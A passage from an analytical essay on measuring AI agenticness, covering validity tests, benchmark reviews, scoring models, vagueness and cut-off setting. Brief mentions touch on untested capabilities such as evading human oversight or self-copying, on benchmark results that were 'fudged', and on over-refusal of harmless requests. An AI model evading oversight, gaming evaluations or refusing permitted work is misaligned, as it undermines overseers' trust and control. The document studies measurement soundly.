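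The phrase lists that Choudhuri and colleagues used show a milder version of this trade-off. If a developer's answer asks AI to act but mentions neither approval nor a veto, the procedure puts it between levels 3 and 4. A developer who assumed she would check the work therefore gets the same label as one who didn't want to check it. Another developer hoped a product manager could specify tests and "AI handles it". The procedure put this at level 5, for AI that acts alone, although the quoted words don't make clear whether a person would review the tests.

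A company could define an assistant's autonomy narrowly, as the number of tool calls it makes before consulting a person. Two engineers with the same log would get the same number. But an assistant that runs forty web searches would score higher than one that makes a single bank transfer without permission. Counting unapproved changes to outside systems would rank these two correctly, but it would leave planning out of the score.

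## Whether the score measures what the term means

The objection that a count of unapproved changes ignores planning is an objection to the count's validity. Researchers look for several kinds of evidence when they assess validity, and the table lists tests for an agenticness score based on five of them.

| Kind of validity | Test for an agenticness score |
|---|---|
| Content | Its criteria cover the important parts of what "agentic" means, and nothing else |
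| Convergent | It ranks systems in much the same order as other measures of agenticness |
| Discriminant | Its ranking differs from the rankings that measures of other things produce, such as general capability |
| Predictive | It helps to forecast events outside the score, such as purchases that nobody approved |
| Consequential | Its use has acceptable effects on what people build, buy and regulate |

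Nobody appears to have applied all five to a published agenticness score. Wallach and colleagues add that evidence from one setting may not apply in another, so a score that helps a bank choose approval steps might be a poor guide for a hospital.

### Coverage of the term

Content validity depends on judgement. A designer could ask programmers, lawyers and buyers who use the word "agentic" what is missing from the criteria or doesn't belong there. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did part of this work by drawing their four dimensions from seven earlier definitions, but nobody appears to have asked an independent panel to review a finished scale.

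Even well-chosen criteria need good indicators. The Agent Compendium, a public website that Lassiter and Bent introduced in 2026, collects existing metrics and benchmarks under Bent's five dimensions of agenticness. The accompanying survey shows that coverage is uneven. For tool use, a single benchmark provides ten measures, with separate ones for whether an agent picks the right tool and whether it fills in the right details. For temporal coherence, which covers memory and consistency over time, all the metrics come from one source and compare a model's internal states at different steps. Outsiders can't read those states in most commercial models.

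The scale of one of these metrics, the hysteresis index, also seems to be reversed. An evaluator gives the system the same test input at two times and measures the distance between the resulting internal states. A stable system should produce a small distance, but the survey treats a low value as a sign of instability. Wallach and colleagues' simplest check, face validity, is whether a measure looks reasonable, and it would catch a problem like this.

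Lassiter and Bent themselves point out several gaps:

- Apart from one measure that rewards short routes, tests of navigation differ from model to model, which makes their results hard to compare.
- No test shows how far an agent with a hybrid design reasons ahead and how far it simply reacts.
- Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality by the tasks that an agent has mastered, without defining mastery. Lassiter and Bent suggest adapting two conditions from research on behaviour: a level of accuracy, and how often the learner reaches it.
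- Researchers need benchmarks for an agent's memory and for its awareness of its current state.

Listing a metric under a dimension doesn't show that it measures that dimension. The survey puts goal completion rate, the percentage of tasks an agent finishes, under goal-directed behaviour, but a pocket calculator finishes every sum without pursuing goals in Bent's sense. The survey also lists the cognitive efficiency score, roughly the amount of text and tool use an agent needs per finished task, under both learning and goal-directed behaviour. If an evaluator used it for both, an agent that needed less text and tool use would score better on both dimensions, and the two scores would correlate even if learning and goal pursuit were unrelated.

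A collection of existing metrics also omits whatever the field has not measured. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Hallucination and reliability accounted for almost 93 per cent of the relevant coverage. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI without help. The analysis covers only public benchmarks, not developers' private tests.

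### How benchmarks define their concepts

Weak definitions are common in AI testing generally. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 2,189, and an AI model narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose the final 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

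Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2 per cent came with a definition of what they tested. Of those definitions, 47.8 per cent were contested, so about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Most benchmarks (61.2 per cent) tested something defined as a composite. One of the review's examples is "agentic capabilities", which combine sub-abilities such as recognising what a user wants and producing output in a fixed format. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such sub-abilities separately.

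Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some evidence of validity accompanied 53.4 per cent, a generous figure because it includes benchmarks whose authors only suggested that their design better captured what users want. In addition, 35.2 per cent were compared with benchmarks that test something similar, which is a first step towards a convergent test.

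These percentages are approximate. Only 46 of the articles were coded by two reviewers, whose average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference, including many of the tests in system cards. But its main finding, that researchers often publish a score before they have settled what it measures, would hold even if the percentages were off by a few points.

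### Agreement with some measures and difference from others

A researcher could run the convergent test on agenticness by having raters score fifty systems on both Bent's scale and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, then comparing the two rankings. The discriminant test would add a ranking by general capability. If all three rankings were nearly the same, the agenticness scores would add little information to a capability benchmark. Nobody appears to have published either test.

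The two tests belong together, because two agenticness scores could agree only because both track capability. Suppose the scores have a correlation of *a* with each other, and correlations of *b* and *c* with capability. Their correlation among equally capable systems is then

(*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)).

If *a* is 0.7 and both *b* and *c* are 0.8, the result is 0.06 / 0.36, or about 0.17. Nearly all of the 0.7 correlation here comes from capability, so it is weaker convergent evidence than it looks.

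Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on ordinary benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They collected the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight whose results were unreliable or barely varied, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. Correlations were often weak between benchmarks that share a safety label, and some pairs under the labels "refusal", "safety detection" and "bias" correlated negatively.

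Some benchmarks probably measure something other than what their names suggest. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

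The scoring method also affected the results. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge was a better predictor of their similarity than whether they tested the same concept. An agenticness scheme could have this problem if one AI judge rated every dimension from the same product page, because a well-written page might raise all the ratings.

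Tests distinguished some concepts from each other well. Tests of over-refusal check whether a model wrongly rejects harmless requests. Models that did well on refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on these tests, a trade-off that a single ranking for "refusal" would have hidden.

Desai and colleagues used only tasks that a model completes in one reply, so they didn't test agents at work. They also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may explain why the capability benchmarks look so alike. Still, an agenticness score based on task results would probably track capability closely. Ratings of permissions and user roles are more likely to differ from capability, since a developer can give a weak model wide permissions.

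### Two models of a composite score

Whether an agenticness scheme's own criteria should correlate with each other depends on how they relate to agenticness. In a reflective model, a single underlying property causes all the ratings:

*xᵢ* = *λᵢA* + *eᵢ*,

where *A* is the property, *xᵢ* is the rating on criterion *i*, *λᵢ* is how strongly the property affects that rating, and *eᵢ* is error. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* uses the PHQ-9, a nine-question test for depression, as an example. If depression causes poor sleep, low mood and tiredness, people who report one of these should tend to report the others.

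In a formative model, the criteria make up the property:

*A* = Σ *γᵢxᵢ* + *ζ*,

where *γᵢ* is the contribution of criterion *i* and *ζ* stands for contributions that the list leaves out. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* gives the example of socio-economic status, which combines occupation, education, residence and income. A pay rise increases a person's status without adding any education, so the criteria need not correlate.

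The difference matters when a designer wants to shorten a scale. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) rates systems on seven dimensions and averages the ratings. The table shows its results for five systems working on a task, including ratings on three of the seven dimensions. The last two columns show the average recalculated without one dimension.

| | Cognitive autonomy | Goal formation | Temporal persistence | Average of all seven | Without cognitive autonomy | Without temporal persistence |
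|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.43 | 2.33 | 2.50 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.43 | 2.33 | 2.50 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.29 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Siri | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.71 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| ChatGPT | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.57 | 1.67 | 1.50 |

Cognitive autonomy and goal formation have a correlation of 1 in this group, while cognitive autonomy and temporal persistence have a correlation of −0.41. A designer using a reflective model would drop temporal persistence as a bad indicator, since it doesn't move with the others. Claude Code would then tie with Hermes Agent and Manus, because persistence was the only dimension on which their ratings differed. This is an improvement under a reflective model, where the difference was only noise, but a loss under a formative model, because no other rating contains the same information.

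Dropping cognitive autonomy leaves these five systems in the same order. In a reflective model, a designer would expect this, since the remaining ratings still measure the same property. In a formative model, the unchanged order may be luck, and dropping the rating could misrank a future system with high cognitive autonomy but little ability to form goals.

Five systems are too few to show which model is right. The scale also covers a sixth, Airi, which was rated by its own developer and has the highest average. Adding Airi changes the correlation between cognitive autonomy and temporal persistence from −0.41 to +0.42.

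The published schemes mostly imply a formative model, though their designers rarely say so. In Bent's scheme, agenticness consists of the characteristics that people associate with agents. She sees links between the dimensions, but dimensions can be linked without sharing a hidden cause. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds up components with declared weights, which also fits a formative model. Developers' choices support this reading too, because a developer can add memory to an assistant without changing its approval settings.

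Within a single dimension, a reflective model often makes more sense. Three tests of tool use should give similar results if they all measure skill with tools, so a designer can reasonably drop a redundant one. Treating Bent's five dimensions the same way would be a mistake.

This limits what correlations can show. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) notes that convergent and discriminant validity are less helpful in formative models, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not correlate. High or low correlations among Bent's dimensions would therefore neither support nor undermine her scheme. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* recommends other evidence, including whether the criteria cover the concept, how much the results change when a designer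 omits a criterion, and how the score relates to things outside it.

Some specialists reject formative measurement altogether. According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, most authors on the subject now consider it a fallacy. A common argument is that a concept exists independently of its measures, so a list of indicators can't determine its meaning. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks agenticness is a real property. It matters less if agenticness is a convenient summary, like socio-economic status, but the designer then has to explain what the summary is for.

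VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, criticises both models. He argues that data will often violate their assumptions because several distinct things usually affect outcomes, not one. For instance, an association between "agenticness" and accidents might come entirely from wide permissions, not memory. He thinks such associations can still have a causal meaning when neither model holds, so a designer can test whether a score predicts anything without first settling the dispute.

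### Forecasting what happens later

To test whether an agenticness score has predictive value, a company could score 200 AI installations before switching them on, then record for a year how often staff had to reverse an unapproved action. A useful score would predict these reversals better than a simpler measure, such as the number of permissions each installation has. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

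If the company adds approval steps to the systems with the highest scores, those systems may cause fewer accidents than the rest, and a valid score would look useless in such a study. The researchers would have to compare systems with the same safeguards, or count the harmful actions that the safeguards blocked.

Existing tests of agents are a weak substitute for measuring dangerous capability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examined three studies of agency and judged construct validity reasonable in one but insufficient in another, a METR study. All three studies acknowledge the gap between using tools on programming tasks and carrying out dangerous work such as weapons engineering. Success at programming tasks may be a step towards such work, but none of the studies tested this.

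Some agent benchmarks may not even predict performance on ordinary jobs. Caban cites a study of ten popular benchmarks, seven of which had faulty tasks. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks. Another study he cites compared real customers with AI models playing customers. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations also understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

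### How use changes a measure

Consequential validity concerns what happens once people start to rely on a score. Few people use agenticness scores yet, so nobody can have tested this properly for them, but there is a record of what has happened when people relied on the word "agentic" and on AI benchmarks.

IT Brew's *How to define an AI agent* reports an increase in "agent-washing", in which software companies rebrand products without autonomous capabilities as agentic. A typical case is an app that follows a scripted workflow. The article names no product, and one of the executives it quotes hadn't come across the practice. The many "agentic" customer-service products that failed to qualify for *The AI Agent Index* are better evidence of agent-washing.

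A score could make this harder, because a buyer can ask for the evidence behind each rating. Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of Trulioo, already asks similar questions about what an agent has access to and how its developer built it. But a score also gives sellers a number to target. They want it high in advertisements and may want it low in compliance files, so regulators would benefit from reading both.

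*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes two cases of what can happen when companies use AI benchmark scores to sell products. In the first, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, admitted in an interview that the results for the Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In the second, OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. The two organisations kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced o3, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This shows a conflict of interest, but not that OpenAI cheated.

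There seems to be no documented case of a developer designing an agent to fall just below an autonomy cut-off, perhaps because no binding law yet uses one. An averaged score would make this easy. If a law applied to systems that score at least 2.4 on the Autonomous Agency Scale, it would cover Manus, which scores 2.43. Its developer could avoid the law by reducing the agent's temporal persistence by one level, which would lower the average to 2.29 but leave its tools and independence unchanged. This would make the product worse for users and probably wouldn't protect the public any better.

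The best defence against gaming the score is to choose criteria on which a developer can't lower a system's score without also reducing the risk, such as whether an agent can send money without approval. A broad average that includes persistence and creativity doesn't meet this condition.

### Choices inside the number

Branford and Kraft also make a political objection, arguing that benchmarks are not neutral because they turn uncertain measurements into public claims about quality and safety, and so shape what developers build. A score can look like a plain fact, but it depends on what somebody decided to count. One analysis that Branford and Kraft cite found that mostly elite Western institutions had created the popular benchmarks it examined, and that several of these over-represented questions about men and Western places.

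The Autonomous Agency Scale gives each system one average for active use and another for what it does while idle. ChatGPT has the lowest of the six averages for active use but the third-highest for idle time, ahead of Manus and Claude Code. Whether ChatGPT is more agentic than Claude Code therefore depends on whether idle behaviour matters, which no measurement can settle. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* lowers a system's score for violations according to their severity, so two evaluators could rank the same systems differently if one considered a privacy breach worse than a wasted payment. The paper warns that scores are comparable only when evaluators use the same settings.

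Wallach and colleagues make the usual reply that published criteria let people dispute these choices, even if they can't assess scoring code. The Autonomous Agency Scale supports this reply because it reports both averages and all the ratings behind them, so anyone can see the effect of idle time. A company that just announced "Claude Code is more agentic than ChatGPT" would have made the same choice without giving critics anything to check. A plain yes or no also involves this choice, because it depends on what somebody decided to count.

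The reply therefore works well against the charge that scores hide choices, provided the designer publishes the ratings and weights along with the total. It works less well when the dispute is about how the ratings are produced rather than how the term is defined. A hospital patient can argue that an agent's access to medical records should count for more, but is unlikely to notice that the instructions to an AI judge treat reading a record as harmless.

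Publishing the weights also doesn't give critics any power over the result. Branford and Kraft's main complaint is that well-funded companies gain most from benchmarks and have the most influence over them, and a published table of weights doesn't reduce that influence. A regulator could go further by consulting the public before it fixes the weights and setting a date to review them. A company that publishes its own scale doesn't have to do either, and it can change the weights whenever a new product scores badly.

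## Borderline cases that grading leaves unsettled

Some verdicts stay doubtful even when nobody objects to the grading scheme's weights. In a borderline case, people who know the facts still disagree or hesitate. Raters also hesitate when they lack facts, but that doubt has a different remedy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* calls a borderline case relative if further inquiry could settle it, and absolute if no possible inquiry could. In its example, a mother can't tell by looking whether her son is obese, so she calculates his body mass index and consults a chart of weight for height. If no possible test could settle the question, the case would be absolute, and the uncertainty would come from the concept of obesity itself. People can also mistake a relative case for an absolute one. An anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage,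 even though the question sounds unanswerable.

The table applies the same question, whether more facts would help, to five sources of trouble in grading AI systems.

| Source of trouble | Real case | Would more facts settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Four autonomous products with no documented way to stop them | Yes |
| An unclear object | Claude Code, which can work like a chatbot or act without approval | No, but naming the mode would |
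| A vague criterion | A web agent that asks before it pays, under a rule about "minimal" oversight | Only in part |
| Equal scores from different profiles | A robot vacuum cleaner that works alone but can't learn | No, unless raters agree on a purpose |
| A score near the cut-off | Two coding models three points apart on a hacking test, with different danger ratings | Usually, unless the true score is almost exactly at the cut-off |

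### Missing information and unclear objects

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 227 of its 1,350 fields, including 135 of the 240 about safety. Business products had the largest share of safety fields blank (66 per cent) and chat products the smallest (44 per cent). The index uses "None" only when something was confirmed to be absent, and "None found" otherwise.

That distinction matters for Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, which can all act autonomously but have no documented stop option. Someone with access to the products could probably check in an afternoon whether they have one. A scheme that scores missing information as a "no" may mark a product down for lacking a feature it has, while a scheme that skips missing information rewards developers for disclosing less. Giving a range of possible scores is more honest because it shows how much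 is unknown. Manus, for example, had public information for only one of eight safety fields. If each field were worth a point and Manus earned the point for that one, its total could be anything from 1 to 8.

Much of the doubt about language models with tools, one of Bent's edge cases, is of this kind. She would count such a model as an agent if its tools have a genuine effect on its environment, it maintains a clear representation of that environment, and it pursues goals in a way that goes beyond simple pattern matching. The developer knows what the tools can change and what the system remembers, and once it discloses this, raters are left with a smaller dispute about the meaning of words such as "genuine".

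*The 2025 AI Agent Index* places Claude Code anywhere from Level 1 to Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy. In plan mode it behaves much like a simple chatbot, but with automatic approval switched on it can take several steps with different tools without asking. Because the level depends on the mode, testing can't determine a single level for Claude Code as a whole.

This is ambiguity rather than vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "child" can mean either offspring or a young person, and that a speaker can say which one she meant. She can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Naming the product, version and mode therefore clarifies what is being graded, but a speaker can't make a vague criterion precise just by saying what she meant.

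It is harder to identify what is being rated when several parties or several agents are involved. HubSpot supplies the platform for its Breeze agents and customers configure them, so a rating of "Breeze" covers a platform from which customers build different agents. Bent also profiles the generative agents of Smallville, a simulated town in which language models control the characters, and their rating partly reflects how well they co-ordinate. If a dozen characters organised a party that no single character had planned, a rater could describe them as one capable group or as twelve modestly capable individuals, and a full record of their messages would not determine which to rate.

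### Vague criteria and mixed profiles

The autonomy criterion in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* requires an agent to operate with "minimal human oversight" and make consequential decisions without continuous user input. ChatGPT Agent can browse websites by itself, but asks its user to approve sensitive steps such as a checkout. A rater who counts interruptions may see very little oversight, while another may consider paying the consequential decision, which the user makes. The index includes ChatGPT Agent, which is reasonable because the index requires only intermediate autonomy. Even with a complete log of the agent's requests, raters would still have to decide how infrequent those requests must be for oversight to count as "minimal".

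Recommendation systems, which choose the next video or product to show, are Bent's other edge case. She says they may qualify if they keep a lasting record of each user, clearly pursue a goal in optimising recommendations, and have a meaningful effect through users' behaviour. Researchers could check the record and measure how much the recommendations change what people watch, but they would still have to decide how large a change is "meaningful".

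Bent's wording makes the goal condition harder to apply. Her minimum requirements exclude fixed optimisation targets and call for planning in several steps, "not just optimization". A recommendation system that always maximises viewing time seems to fail that test, yet her discussion of such systems treats optimising as a possible sign of goal-directed behaviour. Knowing the system's full code would not settle which passage should take precedence.

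The boundary between Claude Code and GitHub Copilot is also vague. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* includes Claude Code because it can do general-purpose tasks by writing and running code, although its entry lists the advertised use as "Coding agent". The Index excludes GitHub Copilot as a narrow, coding-only agent. The principle is sensible, since a program that can run commands can also sort receipts or rename photographs. But the Index is based on public documents, not experiments, so it doesn't compare the two products on the same tasks.

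Such a comparison would settle part of the question. Suppose testers gave both products twenty office jobs unrelated to software. If Claude Code completed eighteen and Copilot two, the different verdicts would look right. If the products completed eighteen and eleven, the testers would know what each can do and could still disagree about whether eleven makes a product "general-purpose". They would also have to say which version of Copilot they tested.

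The robot vacuum cleaner remains a borderline case even if everyone accepts its ratings. Bent rates it intermediate for autonomy and temporal coherence, and "threshold", the lowest level, for environmental interaction and goals. She calls learning its weakest dimension. If the three levels count as 1, 2 and 3, and the vacuum gets a generous 1 for learning, its total is 7 out of 15.

A warehouse scheduler could also score 7 if it learned while running and balanced several linked goals, but had only a short memory, a fixed set of actions and preset responses to faults. Someone worried about machines running unattended overnight would call the vacuum more agentic, while someone worried about a system changing after its safety test would choose the scheduler. They disagree about which properties matter, so more facts about either machine won't settle the question unless they first agree on what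 the grade is for.

Colours present the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), we may be unable to say which of two reddish patches is redder if they differ in hue, brightness and saturation. A total score forces an answer, but that answer depends on how the score combines the dimensions.

### Measurement error near the cut-off

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity but not GPT-5.2-Codex, though their results on the CVE-Bench hacking test differed by only about three successes in 102 attempts. If the attempts were independent, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about half the time. OpenAI had other evidence too, but this test alone could hardly distinguish the models.

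The standard error of measurement shows how far a score is likely to be wrong. MathWorld's *Standard Error of Measurement* starts from the model

*X* = *T* + *E*,

where *X* is the score a rater observes, *T* is the true score and *E* is random error that averages zero. Here the "true" score is what many repeated ratings would average, so it can still measure the wrong concept. If the observed scores have a standard deviation of *s* and the reliability is *r*, the standard error is

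SE = *s*√(1 − *r*).

Suppose a ten-point agenticness scale has a cut-off of 6, a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.80. The standard error is 2 × √0.20 = 0.89. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that a system falls below the cut-off is

*P*(*X* < 6) = Φ((6 − *T*) / SE),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For a system with a true score of 6.5, this is Φ(−0.56), or about 29 per cent.

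| True score | Chance of a score below 6, reliability 0.80 (SE 0.89) | Chance of a score below 6, reliability 0.95 (SE 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 6.1 | 46% | 41% |
| 6.5 | 29% | 13% |
| 7.0 | 13% | 1% |
| 8.0 | 1% | Under 0.001% |

Raising the reliability to 0.95 halves the standard error and more than halves the mistakes for systems at 6.5. It barely helps at 6.1 and doesn't help at all at exactly 6. A system at 8 was already fairly unlikely to be misclassified. The gain is therefore largest for systems a moderate distance from the line, and a regulator with a limited budget would do well to pay for repeat ratings of those systems.

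A single published score does not show this error. *Standard Error of Measurement* (Harvill, 1991), a teaching module for users of educational tests, covers score bands and differences between scores as well as single scores. With a reliability of 0.80, a band of one standard error around an observed 6.5 runs from 5.6 to 7.4 and so includes the cut-off. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 × 0.89 = 1.26. Two products that score 5.5 and 6.5 would get opposite verdicts, although the one-point difference between them is smaller than its standard error.

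An average error for the whole scale can also be misleading. *Estimation of the Conditional Standard Error of Measurement for Stratified Tests* explains that test-takers in pass-or-fail examinations tend to score between 80 and 90 per cent, while the pass mark is between 60 and 70. Errors are larger near the pass mark than where most people score, so the average understates the error for anyone close to failing. A study of agents could have the same flaw if most of its sample were far from the borderline, such as spell-checkers and driverless taxis. Its designers should measure agreement separately for systems that score between about 5 and 7.

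### The heap and the cut-off

Even with perfect measurement, we would still have to decide where the cut-off should be. The sorites paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC, shows why this is hard. One grain of wheat is not a heap. If some number of grains is not a heap, adding one more grain doesn't make it a heap. Repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains are not a heap.

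The same argument works for "agentic". Imagine 101 versions of an office assistant, numbered 0 to 100 by how many kinds of action each can take without approval. Version 0 needs approval for everything and version 100 for nothing. Suppose people agree that version 0 isn't agentic and version 100 is. They would probably also agree that one more kind of unapproved action can't make a non-agentic assistant agentic. But then version 1 isn't agentic, nor is version 2, and so on up to version 100.

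A graded definition avoids the paradox as long as it gives only a score. Version 59 scores 59, version 60 scores 60, and nobody has to say that they are the same. The paradox returns when a rule must classify each version as agentic or not. If the rule calls an assistant agentic at 60, it implies that a single step can matter, and people who couldn't identify the first agentic assistant now can't explain why the cut-off is 60 and not 59. Moving the vagueness to the cut-off is still progress, because everyone can see the number and argue about it, but the choice of 60 is not as precise as the scores.

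Adding a category such as "partly agentic" creates two boundaries where there was one. Twilight separates day from night, but nobody can say exactly when it begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that any finite number of intermediate categories "just delays the inevitable". Bent, for example, uses three levels for each of five dimensions, yet she rates the Smallville agents "intermediate to advanced" on three of them.

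### Is there a true boundary?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries, a view called epistemicism. On this view, one assistant in the series is the first agentic one, and how people use the word "agentic" determines which. Nobody can discover which one it is, because nobody can know all the relevant facts about use or how those facts fix the boundary. Someone who correctly classifies an assistant right beside the boundary is only lucky, since she would probably have said the same about its neighbour on the other side. We can know that an assistant is agentic only if its close neighbours are agentic too.

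Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine and others developed, treats the meaning of "agentic" as incomplete. Many ways of making the word precise are acceptable, and all of them agree on the clear cases. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. If the acceptable cut-offs ran from 40 to 70, "version 80 is agentic" would be true, "version 20 is agentic" would be false, and "version 55 is agentic" would be neither.

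Both views have odd consequences. Williamson's implies that ordinary usage somehow fixes a boundary that no study could find, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even the view's defenders grant it is counterintuitive. Supervaluationists accept that some assistant is the first agentic one, since this is true wherever we draw the line, but deny that it is true of any particular assistant. They also have trouble saying where the range of acceptable cut-offs begins, because if 40 is acceptable, 39 probably is too.

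The two views have different implications for someone choosing a cut-off:

- If Williamson is right, an official who picks 60 may have put the legal line in the wrong place as a description of the word, but neither she nor her critics can ever know. She shouldn't claim to have found the boundary, and should leave a margin around it when she needs to be sure that a system is agentic in the ordinary sense.
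- If the supervaluationists are right, she makes no mistake about the word by choosing 60, because any cut-off in the acceptable range fits its meaning. She can test how much a verdict depends on her choice by trying the whole range. Version 80 passes every time, so its developer has no good complaint about the number 60. Version 62 passes only because of it.

Neither view gives her a reason to prefer 60 to 55. A developer that wants to contest the rule would do better to argue about its effects than about what "agentic" really means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging a stipulated boundary by its simplicity, its fit with clear cases and its fruitfulness. A count of unapproved kinds of action is simple, and a cut-off of 60 fits the clear cases. To judge its fruitfulness, someone would have to check whether systems above the cut-off cause more of the trouble the rule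 is meant to prevent.

Degree theories of truth seem closer to graded definitions, because "version 55 is agentic" could be 0.55 true. But someone would have to justify that number. The vacuum and the scheduler also have no common scale of agency, and claims that they are agentic may have no common scale of truth either.

### A middle verdict, a profile or a panel

Scores near the cut-off of 6 suit a third verdict, "unclear". A designer could call a system "agentic" or "not agentic" only when its score is at least 1.64 standard errors from the cut-off, which would limit the chance of giving a system the wrong label to 5 per cent. With a reliability of 0.80, scores from about 4.5 to 7.5 would be "unclear". With a reliability of 0.95, that range would shrink to between 5.3 and 6.7.

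As the critic can point out, 7.4 and 7.6 now get different verdicts, just as 5.9 and 6.1 did before, but the difference may matter less. If "unclear" means a second round of tests, a system just below 7.5 loses some time, whereas under the old rule a system just below 6 was exempt from every duty. A middle verdict is much less useful if no further step follows. It could then become permanent, like "cannot rule out" for dangerous capabilities, and a court would still have to decide whether the law applied.

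Profiles solve the problem of equal totals. A buyer who sees that a vacuum is intermediate on autonomy and weak on learning has the information she needs, which a total of 7 would hide. But a profile doesn't make a rating such as "minimal oversight" less vague or fill in a blank field. A regulator deciding which of thirty products need an audit must also combine the ratings, and without a published rule may do it differently each time.

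A panel is most useful for vague criteria. Its members can decide that approval at checkout is compatible with "minimal" oversight, publish their reasons and treat the decision as a reference case for the next product. Later applicants can then predict the answer, even though the panel chose a meaning for the word rather than discovering one it always had. A panel with different members might have set a different precedent.

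Panels can also reduce random error if they combine their judgements sensibly. Suppose five members independently score the system whose true score is 6.5, each with a standard error of 0.89. If they vote, the majority wrongly puts it below 6 about 15 per cent of the time. If they average their scores and then apply the cut-off, the error rate falls to about 11 per cent. Averaging does better because a vote treats a score of 5.9 the same as a score of 4.

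Averaging won't help if panel members agree on the score but use different cut-offs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* uses the example of "tall", with a threshold that varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 185 cm would exceed it about 84 per cent of the time, even if his height were measured perfectly. A panel should record scores and verdicts separately. If the scores differ, the members may need better evidence, but if only the verdicts differ, they need to discuss the cut-off.

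### Cut-offs based on purpose and cost

James and Stone, in *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions*, treat setting a standard as "an evaluative decision" that measurement can assist but not replace. ETS's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* tells policymakers to first state why they want a cut-off, which decisions will depend on it, how people make those decisions now, and why a cut-off would improve them. For agents, the answers differ between a security team, a catalogue and an advertising regulator, so a single cut-off is unlikely to serve all three.

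Each of them can choose by weighing the losses from the two possible errors, using the same rule that determines when precautionary safeguards are worthwhile. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm (treating a system as agentic when its true score *T* is below 6) and *M* the loss from missing a system whose true score is 6 or more. Treating the system as agentic is then worthwhile when *P*(*T* ≥ 6) > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

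If all true scores were equally likely before the rating, the corresponding cut-off for the observed score would be

*x* = 6 + SE × *z*,

where *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *F* / (*F* + *M*) below it. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, that share is 0.1 and *z* is −1.28, so the cut-off drops to 6 − 1.28 × 0.89 = 4.9. The cost ratios in the table are invented.

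| Purpose | Cost of a miss : cost of a false alarm | Cut-off, reliability 0.80 | Cut-off, reliability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring approval before payments | 9 : 1 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Listing products in a catalogue | 1 : 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Allowing "agentic" in an advertisement | 1 : 9 | 7.1 | 6.6 |

A better measure would move the cut-offs for payments and advertisements closer to 6 and leave the catalogue's cut-off unchanged. The security team would then need a smaller safety margin, so it would require fewer unnecessary approvals. The formula allows only for measurement error around a line that somebody has already chosen, and a team that cares about small payments might also want to move the line itself.

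With several cut-offs, a product that scores 5.5 would need approval steps but couldn't be advertised as agentic, which its developer may find absurd. Most of the absurdity disappears if each rule names its purpose, for example "requires payment approval", and leaves out the word "agentic". Separate cut-offs also reduce the safe-harbour problem, because a developer that stops just short of one cut-off avoids only the duty attached to it.

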